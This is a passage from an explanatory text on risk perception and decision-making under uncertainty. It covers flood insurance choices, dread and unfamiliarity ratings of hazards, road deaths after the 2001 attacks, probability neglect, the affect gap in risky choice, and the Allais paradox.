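**Government aid** makes disaster insurance less valuable if households expect the aid to cover much of their loss. Collier and colleagues cite research showing that general programmes such as unemployment insurance also support people after catastrophes, so households are less exposed than economists once thought. Small losses attract no such aid, so people have a reason to insure them first. But aid that arrives only after disasters can't explain why anyone would pay $74 to avoid an expected loss of $42.

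Mortgages can have a similar effect. If a flood destroys a $100,000 house with a $95,000 mortgage, an owner who can default and walk away loses only $5,000 of equity, and the lender bears most of the remaining loss. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* reports that people buy more flood insurance when their home equity rises and less when it falls, and its tests suggest that the option to default acts as insurance. This is strong evidence that some uninsured borrowers are responding to how much they themselves stand to lose. This explanation applies less well to people who own their homes outright.

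**Distrust of insurers** would reduce demand for flood cover. A household that thinks there is a one-in-four chance its insurer will refuse to pay should value the policy at no more than three quarters of the usual amount, and a risk-averse one should value it even less, because it could lose both the premium and the house. But distrust should also make people reluctant to pay for lower deductibles, unless they expect insurers to pay small claims and dispute large ones.

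**Tight budgets** are a better candidate because they could account for both halves of the pattern. A household with little cash may be unable to find $1,000 after an accident and also unable to afford a flood premium. Sydnor's figure of $5,000 is plausible as a household's available savings, though not as its total wealth. In the 2016 analysis, Collier and colleagues tested this idea using property values as a stand-in for income. If tight budgets were the explanation, richer households should have chosen higher deductibles, but the researchers found no consistent relationship. Owners of both cheap and expensive homes preferred the two lowest deductibles. However, property value is a poor measure of cash, and the sample did not include people who could not afford a policy.

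**Underestimating the damage** could keep people from buying flood insurance even if they know how likely a flood is. The median flood claim is about 9% of a home's value, but the average is 20.3% because a few floods destroy most of the building. Someone who pictures a typical flood in a $100,000 house would expect $9,000 of damage and put the fair premium at about $120, less than half the correct $270. In the New York survey after Hurricane Sandy, people who put flooding below their threshold of concern gave lower estimates of both damage and probability, so the two errors may often occur together. The high coverage limits on purchased policies suggest that few buyers were thinking only of a typical flood.

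**Confusion** about how policies work is easier to show. About a third of the flood policyholders chose a limit above the cost of rebuilding, although the programme never pays more than that cost. Some may have been guarding against a low valuation, and others may have insured the market price of the house. But confusion does not necessarily lead people to choose low deductibles. *Do People Have a Bias for Low-Deductible Insurance?* reports an experiment on health plans in which only slightly more than half of participants chose a low-deductible plan even when it was best for them. When the experimenters switched the default plan between rounds, 58% kept the plan they had already chosen.

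Defaults also matter in flood insurance. Among households with a default deductible of $500, 82% kept it, and among those with a default of $1,000, 72% did. Yet when Collier and colleagues excluded households that kept the default, the remaining households' choices still implied a risk-aversion coefficient of 108, compared with 139 for the full sample. Inertia explains part of the preference for low deductibles, but people who made an active choice also paid a lot to avoid small losses.

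**Sales practices** have a clearer effect on coverage limits. Collier and Ragin (2019), in *The Influence of Sellers on Contract Choice*, found large differences between insurers in the limits chosen by 180,000 households, even though private insurers sell the federal flood policies at identical prices and bear none of the risk. About 12% of new policyholders chose limits above their home's estimated rebuilding cost, and the share ranged from zero at some insurers to a third at others. *Insuring large stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2022), the published study of the coverage limits, concludes that full cover is probably explained by some combination of distorted probabilities and an industry that encourages people to insure fully. Part of what looks like heavy weighting of a disaster may therefore be an agent's advice, which homeowners who never ask about floods may never hear.

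## Why are some dangers feared more than their death tolls suggest?

Some survey respondents would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause. They can't have been thinking only of the odds of a crash. People also seem to judge technologies by more than the deaths they cause. Americans in a 2013 survey rated nuclear power as a greater risk than smoking, even though smoking kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year and nuclear power kills hardly any.

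### From accident records to rating scales

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to infer which risks society accepts. Starr compared the deaths per hour from activities such as driving, flying and hunting with the money people spend on them or gain from them, and concluded that people tolerate voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. This method assumes that people know the risks they run and could avoid them. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, mention psychometric surveys as another way to find out what people will accept.

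Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published such a survey in 1978. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies. Participants rated each one on nine seven-point scales, which covered:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily, and whether skill or care can control it
- how new it is, and how well scientists and the people exposed understand it
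- how soon it kills, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the survey online with 75 Americans in 2013. The table shows some of their average ratings. The last column is the rated risk of dying, on a scale where each participant gave the least risky item a 10.

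| Hazard | Involuntary | Controllable | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Risk of dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 50 |
| X-rays | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 20 |

Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but few people dread X-rays. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) suggest that people associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons.

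Many of the nine ratings rise and fall together. In the 1978 ratings, for example, hazards that people faced involuntarily also tended to seem new and poorly understood. Factor analysis replaces overlapping ratings with a few summary scores. The first score is the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between hazards. The second is the combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation. In 1978 these scores captured 59% and 21% of the variation, so two scores could replace the nine ratings and keep 80% of the variation.

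Researchers call the two dimensions unfamiliarity, or unknown risk, and dread risk. In a 1987 review, Slovic mapped 81 hazards that people had rated on 18 scales, and nuclear power scored high on both dimensions. By 2013 it still scored high on dread but ranked only tenth of 30 on unfamiliarity. Lack of control was part of the unfamiliarity dimension in 1978, but part of the dread dimension in 2013 and in several studies in between.

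### What the averages hide

The 2013 participants ranked the risks of the 30 hazards much as the Oregon group had, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two rankings. Dread and unfamiliarity together explained 60% of the variation in average risk ratings. But among equally dreaded hazards, the less familiar ones got lower ratings, which is evidence against a general fear of the unknown. Handguns and smoking, whose dangers are well known, were near the top. Dread may raise risk ratings, but people may also dread a hazard because they already believe it is deadly.

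These results describe average ratings, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that averages can exaggerate how consistent individuals are. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg made this a central objection. He argued that the scales explain only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in individuals' ratings.

Both figures can be true at once. Suppose differences between hazards account for 25% of the variation in individual ratings, the scales capture those differences perfectly, and the rest comes from personal differences and chance. Averaging the ratings of 33 people, the number who rated risk in 2013, shrinks the variation from personal differences and chance to a thirty-third of its size, so the same scales explain about 92% of the variation in the averages. The method therefore predicts which hazards will alarm the public much better than it predicts which people will be alarmed.

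The two dimensions may not suit every hazard either. *Public health crisis as a stress test* reports that ratings of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines did not always separate into dread and unfamiliarity. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. They found that models built from text and word associations predicted these ratings about as well as the traditional scales did.

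Most recent research on attitudes to AI does not place it on the dread and unfamiliarity scales. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), for example, instead uses a national Pew survey to sort American adults into groups with different views of AI's risks and benefits, which addresses the objection about averages. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, describes research in which people's opinions of AI applications depended more on how useful they seemed than on how risky. A high dread score for AI would in any case be weak evidence of how likely people think an AI catastrophe is.

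### What experts and lay people mean by risk

*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 study by the Oregon researchers, compared experts with League members, students and members of a community club. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts thought it much less risky. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with the best estimates of annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the three lay groups. Annual deaths therefore accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but at most 38% in any lay group's ratings.

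Ignorance of the death tolls explains only part of this difference. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how often 41 causes of death kill people. Participants usually knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also made large errors about particular causes, such as thinking that homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed 11 times as many.

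Newspapers may have contributed to these errors. The two newspapers that researchers examined ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did. People's estimates of how often each cause of death occurred closely matched newspaper coverage, even after the researchers allowed for the true death rates. Slovic and colleagues note, though, that public concerns may also influence what newspapers print.

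People's rankings of hazards are more reliable than their numerical estimates. When asked directly how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die, participants answered 393 on average. Others were told that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year and were asked to estimate the total deaths. Their average answer implied a death rate of 6 in 100,000.

Nuclear power is the clearest case in which lay people judged risk by something other than deaths in an average year. League of Women Voters members and students gave it the highest rating for risk but the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, apparently because they were thinking about a disaster. *Rating the Risks* reports that almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study estimated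 that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening each year with 100 reactors.

The expected loss from an accident depends on its probability as well as its death toll. At the Reactor Safety Study's odds, an accident that killed 100,000 people would add an average of 0.05 deaths a year. If the chance were 1 in 100 a year, it would add 1,000. Many opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, so they disagreed with the experts about both probability and what counts as risk. An official review later concluded that the study had understated the margin of error in its estimates, though the reviewers could not determine by how much.

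### A thousand deaths at once

People may fear nuclear power partly because they believe that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths over a year. Suppose the badness of an accident is Nᵃ, where N is the number of deaths. If a is 1, only the total number of deaths matters. If a is 1.2, one accident that kills 1,000 people is about four times as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

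People have practical reasons to give large accidents more weight than their death tolls alone would justify. Large accidents can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community that would have recovered from the same losses spread over time. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) mentions an evolutionary version of this argument, in which losing many members at once could have left a band of hunter-gatherers too small to survive. An accident can also reveal that a technology is more dangerous than people thought. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed no one immediately, but it strengthened opposition to nuclear power.

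Prospect theory's value function implies that 1,000 deaths at once would seem less bad than 1,000 separate deaths. If people's response to deaths flattens as their response to money does, with an exponent of 0.88, the single disaster would seem only about 437 times as bad as one death. But in the theory, people also overweight small probabilities, so a rare disaster can seem worse than a steady toll. With Tversky and Kahneman's weight for a 1-in-1,000 loss, a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths would count 3.7 times as much as one certain death a year, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Someone can therefore fear the disaster more without thinking that each death in it matters more.

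Surveys give only weak evidence that catastrophic potential, meaning whether a hazard kills many people at once, has a separate effect on rated risk. In 1978, rated risk correlated significantly with dread and with how likely a mishap was to be fatal, but not with catastrophic potential. In 2013, catastrophic potential did not predict rated risk once Fox-Glassman and Weber controlled for the other eight scales. But their analysis covered only 30 hazards and the scales were closely related, so it could easily have missed an effect.

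In 1995, the economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes reported that people valued safety on the London Underground more than safety on the roads, apparently because passengers lacked control and choice. They found no significant premium for preventing large accidents.

Avoiding catastrophes can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Suppose one policy will certainly kill Ann and spare Bob, while another gives each an independent 50% chance of dying. Both policies cause one death on average. The second seems fairer because it shares the risk, but it creates a 25% chance that both will die. A government that always prefers the smaller chance of multiple deaths would have to choose the policy that kills Ann.

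### Road deaths after September 2001

Fear of one kind of danger can lead people into another. After terrorists crashed four airliners in the United States on 11 September 2001, Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that some Americans had avoided flying, driven instead and died on the road. The first estimate, in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), was 353 extra deaths in three months. Gigerenzer extended it to a year in 2006:

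1. The average number of fatal crashes in each month from 1996 to 2000 gave a baseline.
2. From January to August 2001, there were about nine more fatal crashes a month than in those years, so Gigerenzer added nine to each month's baseline.
3. Crashes exceeded this adjusted baseline by 317 from October to December 2001 and by 1,188 from January to September 2002, or 1,505 in all.
4. With 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that makes 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 people who died on the planes.

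Travel data fit the explanation. Air travel in October 2001 was 20% lower than a year earlier. Growth in miles driven rose from 0.9% before the attacks to about 3% in the year after them, then fell to 0.5%. On rural interstates, where people make many long trips, growth reached 5.2% in the first three months after the attacks.

But the extra driving seems too small to explain all the deaths. Miles driven grew only about two percentage points faster than earlier in 2001. If there are normally about 3,000 fatal crashes a month and crashes rise in proportion to miles, two points would add about 720 fatal crashes in a year, less than half of the 1,505.

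*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) reviews the dispute that followed. Su and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91% a year since 1970, so the growth after the attacks was normal. They found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast and attributed it to stress, which could have made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with data for each state. Monthly driving per person had risen by 27.2 miles from a year earlier, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the previous five years. Driving rose more in states with more highways or cars per person, and deaths rose with miles driven rather than with closeness to New York.

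Their reply suggests that people probably did drive more, but deaths per mile also rose, so stress may have contributed. New airport security may also have put people off flying for reasons other than fear. Economists who controlled for weather, road conditions and time trends estimated 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's figure, and as many as 2,300 in all. A critical comment on the 2004 article, also titled *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raises the possibility of an ecological fallacy, a mistaken inference about individuals from totals, because national figures can't show that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

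Attacks elsewhere had different effects. After bombs killed 191 people on Madrid trains in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* reports no extra road deaths, and driving also fell. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ayton and colleagues found 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than expected and 10.6% more cycling. In the second half of the year, there were 214 more cyclist casualties, mostly injuries, than predicted, but car casualties did not rise. Cyclist casualties had already been 35 above prediction in the first half, so the bombings may account for somewhat fewer than 214. The harm caused by avoidance evidently depends on what people can switch to.

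### When is dread a mistake?

Travellers who drove instead of flying probably increased their risk of dying. Gigerenzer cites an estimate that a nonstop flight is about as dangerous as driving 12 miles. By that estimate, a 600-mile drive is 50 times as dangerous as the flight it replaces, so driving would have been safer only if the risk of flying had risen more than 50-fold. Many people may never have made this comparison, and strong fear may make people less sensitive to probability.

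*Risk Within Reason* extends this criticism to public policy. It argues that society often gives too much weight to unlikely but striking dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and does too little to reduce voluntary risks from cars and diet. Spending money on a dreaded hazard leads to additional deaths if the same money would save more people elsewhere.

Slovic and colleagues reject the view that public fear of nuclear power is irrational. Experts disagreed about the risks and had been badly wrong before, as when they let people watch atomic bomb tests at close range. People can also judge the probabilities correctly and still care about things a death count leaves out: whether they chose a risk, whether they can control it, whether it threatens future generations and whether those who bear it share in the benefits.

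The ratings alone can't show how much of the fear reflects such values, because the surveys asked about the risk of dying. Someone might give nuclear power a high rating because they object to having the risk imposed on them, or because they expect a meltdown. A better test is to tell people the death tolls and then ask which deaths they would choose to prevent. If they would give up some safety on the roads to prevent fewer deaths from a risk they can't control, their choice doesn't come from misjudging the death tolls. The London Underground study suggests that people do give more weight to deaths from risks they can't control or didn't choose, but it doesn't support the idea that deaths count for more when they happen together.

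## Does fear make people ignore how likely a harm is?

After the attacks of September 2001, some people who refused to fly admitted that another attack was very unlikely to kill them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this reaction probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotion, people respond to how bad it would be and pay little attention to its probability. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that large differences in probability still matter to frightened people, but much less than standard theories predict.

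The claim can be made precise by dividing the price people would pay to avoid a 99% chance of some harm by the price they would pay to avoid a 1% chance of it. This ratio is 99 for someone who follows expected value. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas it is about 37, and it is the same for every harm because prospect theory applies one weighting curve to all outcomes. If Sunstein is right, the ratio should be lower for a frightening harm than for a loss of money.

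### Shocks and kisses

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that might end in a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", or in a $20 penalty. Each participant read one probability and stated the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Sunstein reports the median answers:

| Harm | Price to avoid a 1% chance | Price to avoid a 99% chance | Ratio |
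|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

The answers for the penalty are fairly close to prospect theory's predictions of about 50 cents and $19, but the answers for the shock are very different from them. However, people can multiply a $20 penalty by its probability, while a shock has no stated dollar value to multiply. Someone who doesn't know how much avoiding a shock is worth might name a few dollars at either probability without feeling much fear.

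Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested a pleasant outcome by asking 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite movie star. The kiss was chosen by 7 of the 20 people who were certain to get their prize, and by 14 of the other 20, who had only a 1% chance of getting it. This fits the idea that a small chance counts for more when the outcome is exciting.

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate the result with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project covering 36 countries and territories. When the kiss was certain, 51% of participants chose it, compared with 47% when it was unlikely. The difference was small but statistically significant, and in the opposite direction from the original.

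This failed replication removes the evidence from the kiss study, but it is weaker evidence about fear, since a kiss isn't frightening. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the 2001 experiments. However, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009) mention a revised shock experiment of their own, in which people would pay about as much to eliminate a 1% chance of a shock as to avoid a certain one. That supports the original finding but doesn't show whether people were afraid or merely unsure what to pay.

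### Worry and judgment can come apart

In 2001, George Loewenstein and three colleagues, including Hsee, proposed an explanation called the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. On their account, people judge a risk and have feelings about it at the same time. The judgment depends mostly on how likely and how severe the outcome is, while the feelings depend more on how vividly people can picture it and on their past experience. When the two conflict, the feelings often determine what people do.

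In one experiment, people's heart rates before a possible shock did not differ between a 50% chance of a shock and a certain one. Other research found that anxious people were more cautious than others when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for a hypothetical person. If anxiety had simply made them think bad outcomes were more likely, they should have been more cautious for the other person too.

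But people's choices can depend on probability even when their feelings do not. Sunstein describes a study in which people stated the most they would pay for risky investments. The amounts changed with the probability of a loss, but the worry people reported hardly changed. Heart rates and ratings of worry are therefore weak evidence about decisions.

### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein tested decisions more directly by asking 83 University of Chicago law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100,000. Half the students read only that the risk was of cancer, and the rest read a gruesome description of the disease. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later asked 67 Harvard students the same questions. The table gives the average answers.

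| Risk eliminated | Chicago, plain | Chicago, gruesome | Harvard, plain | Harvard, gruesome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $71 | $133 | $59 | $211 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 | $241 | $250 |
| Ratio | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

A tenfold difference in risk had less effect on how much people at both universities would pay when the description was gruesome. Chicago students who read the gruesome description would pay the equivalent of $133 million per cancer prevented when the risk was smaller, but $24 million when it was larger.

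The effect of emotion is less certain than the table suggests. In Chicago, the difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant, and the Harvard groups had only 13 to 20 students each. The answer form could also have produced part of the difference. Students ticked one of seven amounts, the highest of which was "$800 or more", so someone who would pay $200 to remove the smaller risk could not give a price ten times as high for the larger one. The gruesome description raised prices for the smaller risk, so this limit would have reduced the ratio between the two prices more in those groups.

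Even the plain ratios are far below ten, as expected from the ordinary weighting curve. At probabilities this small, Tversky and Kahneman's formulas imply a ratio of about six, or about two if Prelec's curve replaces theirs. Other studies that Sunstein reviews did not try to frighten people and found even less sensitivity to probability. In one, people offered the same amount on average for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million, but each participant saw only one of these numbers and had nothing to compare it with. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

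A study by Peter Sandman and colleagues compared people's reactions to nuclear waste, which makes people angry at whoever is responsible, and radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. People responded the same way to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1 million. They found waste much more threatening than radon when the risks were identical. Replacing radon with waste had almost as much effect as making the risk 4,000 times larger.

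Zeckhauser and Sunstein suggest that people may want compensation for the outrage itself, so these answers need not be a mistake about probability. Someone who objects to a company burying waste near their home may object just as strongly whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

### Side effects and equivalent sums of money

A fairer comparison would match each frightening outcome with a monetary loss that the same person considers equally bad. In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) did this with students in Basel. The students first said how much extra they would pay for a drug without a particular side effect, such as insomnia, depression or memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs that might cause side effects, and between pairs of gambles that replaced each side effect with the amount they had named.

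Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected loss is 3 francs for fever and 2.50 francs for insomnia, so a student who follows expected value would risk insomnia, while one who ignores probability and avoids the worse outcome would risk fever. The same reasoning applies to a choice between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

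Many students chose differently when the outcomes were side effects rather than money. In the larger of the two side-effect studies, with 96 students, they took the option with the better expected value 72% of the time for money and 57% for side effects. A rule that avoids the worse outcome and ignores probability best described 21% of students when they chose between sums of money and 76% when they chose between drugs. An earlier study with 40 students found the same pattern. Pachur and colleagues call the difference the affect gap.

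They also fitted the log-odds weighting curve to the students' combined choices. For money, sensitivity to probability was 0.597, not far from the average of 0.68 in the wider literature. For side effects it was 0.001, so the curve was almost perfectly flat. The table shows both curves.

| Stated probability | Weight for money | Weight for side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.84 |
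| 50% | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Only the flatness of the second curve is informative, because its height doesn't affect which drug looks better. If every probability has the same weight, raising that weight makes both drugs look worse by the same proportion. The 40-student study also produced a flat curve for side effects, but its height was only about 0.09. The table therefore doesn't show that people treat a 1% chance of insomnia as an 84% chance.

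The fitted curve also exaggerates how completely students ignored the odds. In the larger study, they had to click on boxes to reveal each outcome and probability. They opened probability boxes an average of 5.5 times per problem for money and 4.0 times for side effects, or about 50% and 47% of all clicks. Most students evidently looked at the probabilities but gave them little weight. Using a model that allowed for random guessing, Pachur and colleagues also estimated that guessing accounted for 5% of choices about money and 23% of choices about side effects.

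A third study asked 80 students to choose between chances of winning hotel amenities such as a sea view. It found a gap in choices but no flattening of the curve. This result and the failed replication of the kiss study suggest that if emotion flattens the curve, it does so mainly for harms.

The main rival explanation is that side effects are hard to put a monetary value on. Peter McGraw and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that emotional outcomes are usually described in words and money in numbers, which makes money easier to combine with a probability. Pachur and colleagues reply that even among the side effects, which were all described in words, students were less sensitive to the probability of the more upsetting ones. They also found in a separate experiment that people remained less sensitive to the probability of side effects even when the screen showed each one beside its monetary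 equivalent.

These replies make it unlikely that the format explains the whole effect. But a broader version of the objection could still hold, because people may be less sure what avoiding memory loss is worth to them than what avoiding fever is worth, even with a price on the screen. *An affect-based computational framework for modeling risky choice with nonmonetary outcomes* proposes a model that doesn't use prices. It measures how bad an outcome is by how people say it would make them feel, relative to the worst outcome in the same problem. If probability still matters less for upsetting outcomes in such a model, errors in pricing can't be the reason.

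### From no concern to alarm

Most people give no thought to most dangers. Sunstein cites a study in which people learned that a car trip had a 1-in-4-million chance of killing them, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. A vivid image can make people care about a risk even though its odds haven't changed, and Sunstein describes the risk as having come "on-screen" when this happens.

A threshold of concern and a flat curve would together produce such a jump. Once an image makes a person take a risk seriously, they give it much the same weight whether its probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million. In the summer of 2001, American news media covered shark attacks heavily, with 940 references in one database in a single month. The public demanded action and governments adopted new rules, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had become more common.

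Images can also lead people to overestimate a probability rather than neglect it, because people often judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. Under Tversky and Kahneman's formulas, a swimmer who sees an image of a shark attack and becomes willing to pay ten times as much for protection must think an attack about 19 times as likely as before. If the swimmer's estimate has not changed, the image must have increased the amount through attention or fear. Sunstein acknowledges that overestimation and neglect are hard to tell apart in practice, and few observers of public scares ask people for their estimates before and after.

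Discussing a tiny risk tends to increase concern even when most of the discussion is credible reassurance, perhaps because it helps people picture the harm. People also tend to give more weight to the more alarming of two conflicting reports. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, participants did so whether the higher estimate of a risk came from industry or from government.

### Should government respond to the fear?

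Sunstein argues that American law already treats probability neglect as a fault in regulators. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that a workplace safety agency couldn't regulate a chemical simply because it caused cancer, but first had to show that the risk was significant. In 1991 an appeals court struck down a ban on asbestos products, noting that the ban on asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of at least $43 million each. An agency that never estimates the probability of harm can't show that its rules meet these tests.

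Public fear is a harder problem, because voters may demand protection from a danger that experts consider trivial. Sunstein argues that government should first try to inform people. If that fails, it should compare the cost of acting with the benefits, and count relief from fear as a benefit, because fear is unpleasant in itself and changes behaviour, as when people give up flying. He therefore rejects both the technocratic view that government should ignore the fear and the populist view that it should act simply because the public is afraid.

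Suppose a city of 1 million people could spend $30 million to remove a 1-in-1-million risk of death from its water. The programme would prevent one death on average. If the city values that at $10 million, the safety benefit falls $20 million short of the cost, so the programme is worthwhile only if it also relieves fear worth more than $20 per person. Sunstein concedes that researchers have hardly begun to measure the value of such relief. The arsenic answers don't isolate it, because they combine the value of safety, the value of relief and any error people make when they don't know how to price a tiny risk. If that error is large, the answers overstate how much fear there is to relieve.

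Counting fear as a harm could also justify measures that comfort people without protecting them. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening, which often misses weapons in tests, to a police horse's hoofbeats at night, which reassure residents more than a patrol car does. But regulating a danger can also reinforce people's belief that it is worth fearing, and some travellers may drive to avoid burdensome screening.

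Sunstein recommends that officials reduce public concern by changing the subject rather than repeating that a risk is small. If frightened people neglect probabilities, Pachur and colleagues instead recommend making the numbers easier to notice, for example with a grid of icons in which a few are coloured. The nuclear waste study gives this approach modest support. Comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced the effect of outrage, but it was still nearly as large as the effect of a 2,000-fold increase in the risk.

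## Why do people pay extra to remove a risk completely?

When people put a price on avoiding a frightening harm, they often care little whether its chance is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1 million, but they can care a great deal whether it is zero. Zero-risk bias is a preference for eliminating one risk completely over a larger reduction in total risk. A likely source is the certainty effect, the extra value people give to a sure thing. Kahneman and Tversky described this effect in 1979, building on two choices that the French economist Maurice Allais had devised in 1953.

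### Allais's two choices

The table shows the choices as Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, present them.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice with a sure option | 100 million francs for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice without one | 11% chance of 100 million | 10% chance of 500 million |

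Many people take the sure 100 million in the top row and the 10% chance of 500 million in the bottom row. No utility function allows both answers. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Preferring the sure sum means that

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100), and so 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500).

Preferring the 10% chance of 500 million in the bottom row means that

0.10 × u(500) > 0.11 × u(100),

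which contradicts the line above. The top row is simply the bottom row with an 89% chance of 100 million added to both options, so the two answers together violate the independence axiom.

Probability weighting can explain the answers. Under Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, raising a probability from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, about ten times as much as raising it from 10% to 11%. But the curve produces both answers only if people value 500 million francs between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as 100 million. Under the 1992 value function they value it about four times as much, so a person with those parameters would choose the chance at 500 million both times.

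Kahneman and Tversky found a similar reversal with smaller sums. As al-Nowaihi and Dhami report, 80% of 95 people preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The 1992 formulas predict both majority choices.

### A fragile result

Allais's pattern is famous, but many people don't show it. In one test with dollars in place of francs, 44% of 236 people gave Allais's pair of answers, 7% gave the opposite inconsistent pair, and about half gave answers consistent with expected utility. Across 81 experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues found the pattern mainly when the prizes were large and hypothetical, and when the middle prize was close to the top one. They also describe a laboratory study with small prizes, in which only 5% of participants were inconsistent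 in either direction when the money was hypothetical, and 8% when it was real.

The pattern tends to reverse when the riskier option moves equal amounts of probability to the best and worst prizes. People then gamble when a sure sum is available and choose the safer option when it isn't, which a general attraction to certainty can't explain. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, examined 143 versions of the problem with 3,000 and 4,000 pounds and reached a similar conclusion.

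Random error could produce some of the reversals. Dividing all the probabilities by four makes the two gambles closer in value, so people make more mistakes, and their choices move closer to an even split even if their underlying preferences fit expected utility theory. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by asking 900 people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of the kind Kahneman and Tversky described. Still, random error could more easily turn an 80% majority into 60% than into the 35% that Kahneman and Tversky observed.

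Even where the reversals are real, prospect theory may not correctly explain them. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, tested many versions of the two problems and found patterns that no leading theory explains. However, all these gambles offer gains, and most of the evidence on removing dangers comes from other studies.

### One bullet or four

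Kahneman and Tversky asked readers to imagine having to play Russian roulette. Most people feel they would pay much more to remove the only bullet from a six-chamber revolver than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three. Either payment lowers the chance of death by about 17 percentage points.

Al-Nowaihi and Dhami say that someone who follows expected utility should pay the same amount in both cases. That is true only if money would be worth as much to the player's heirs as to the player. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that money is worth less to someone who will probably not live to spend it, so the player has a reason to pay more when there are four bullets.

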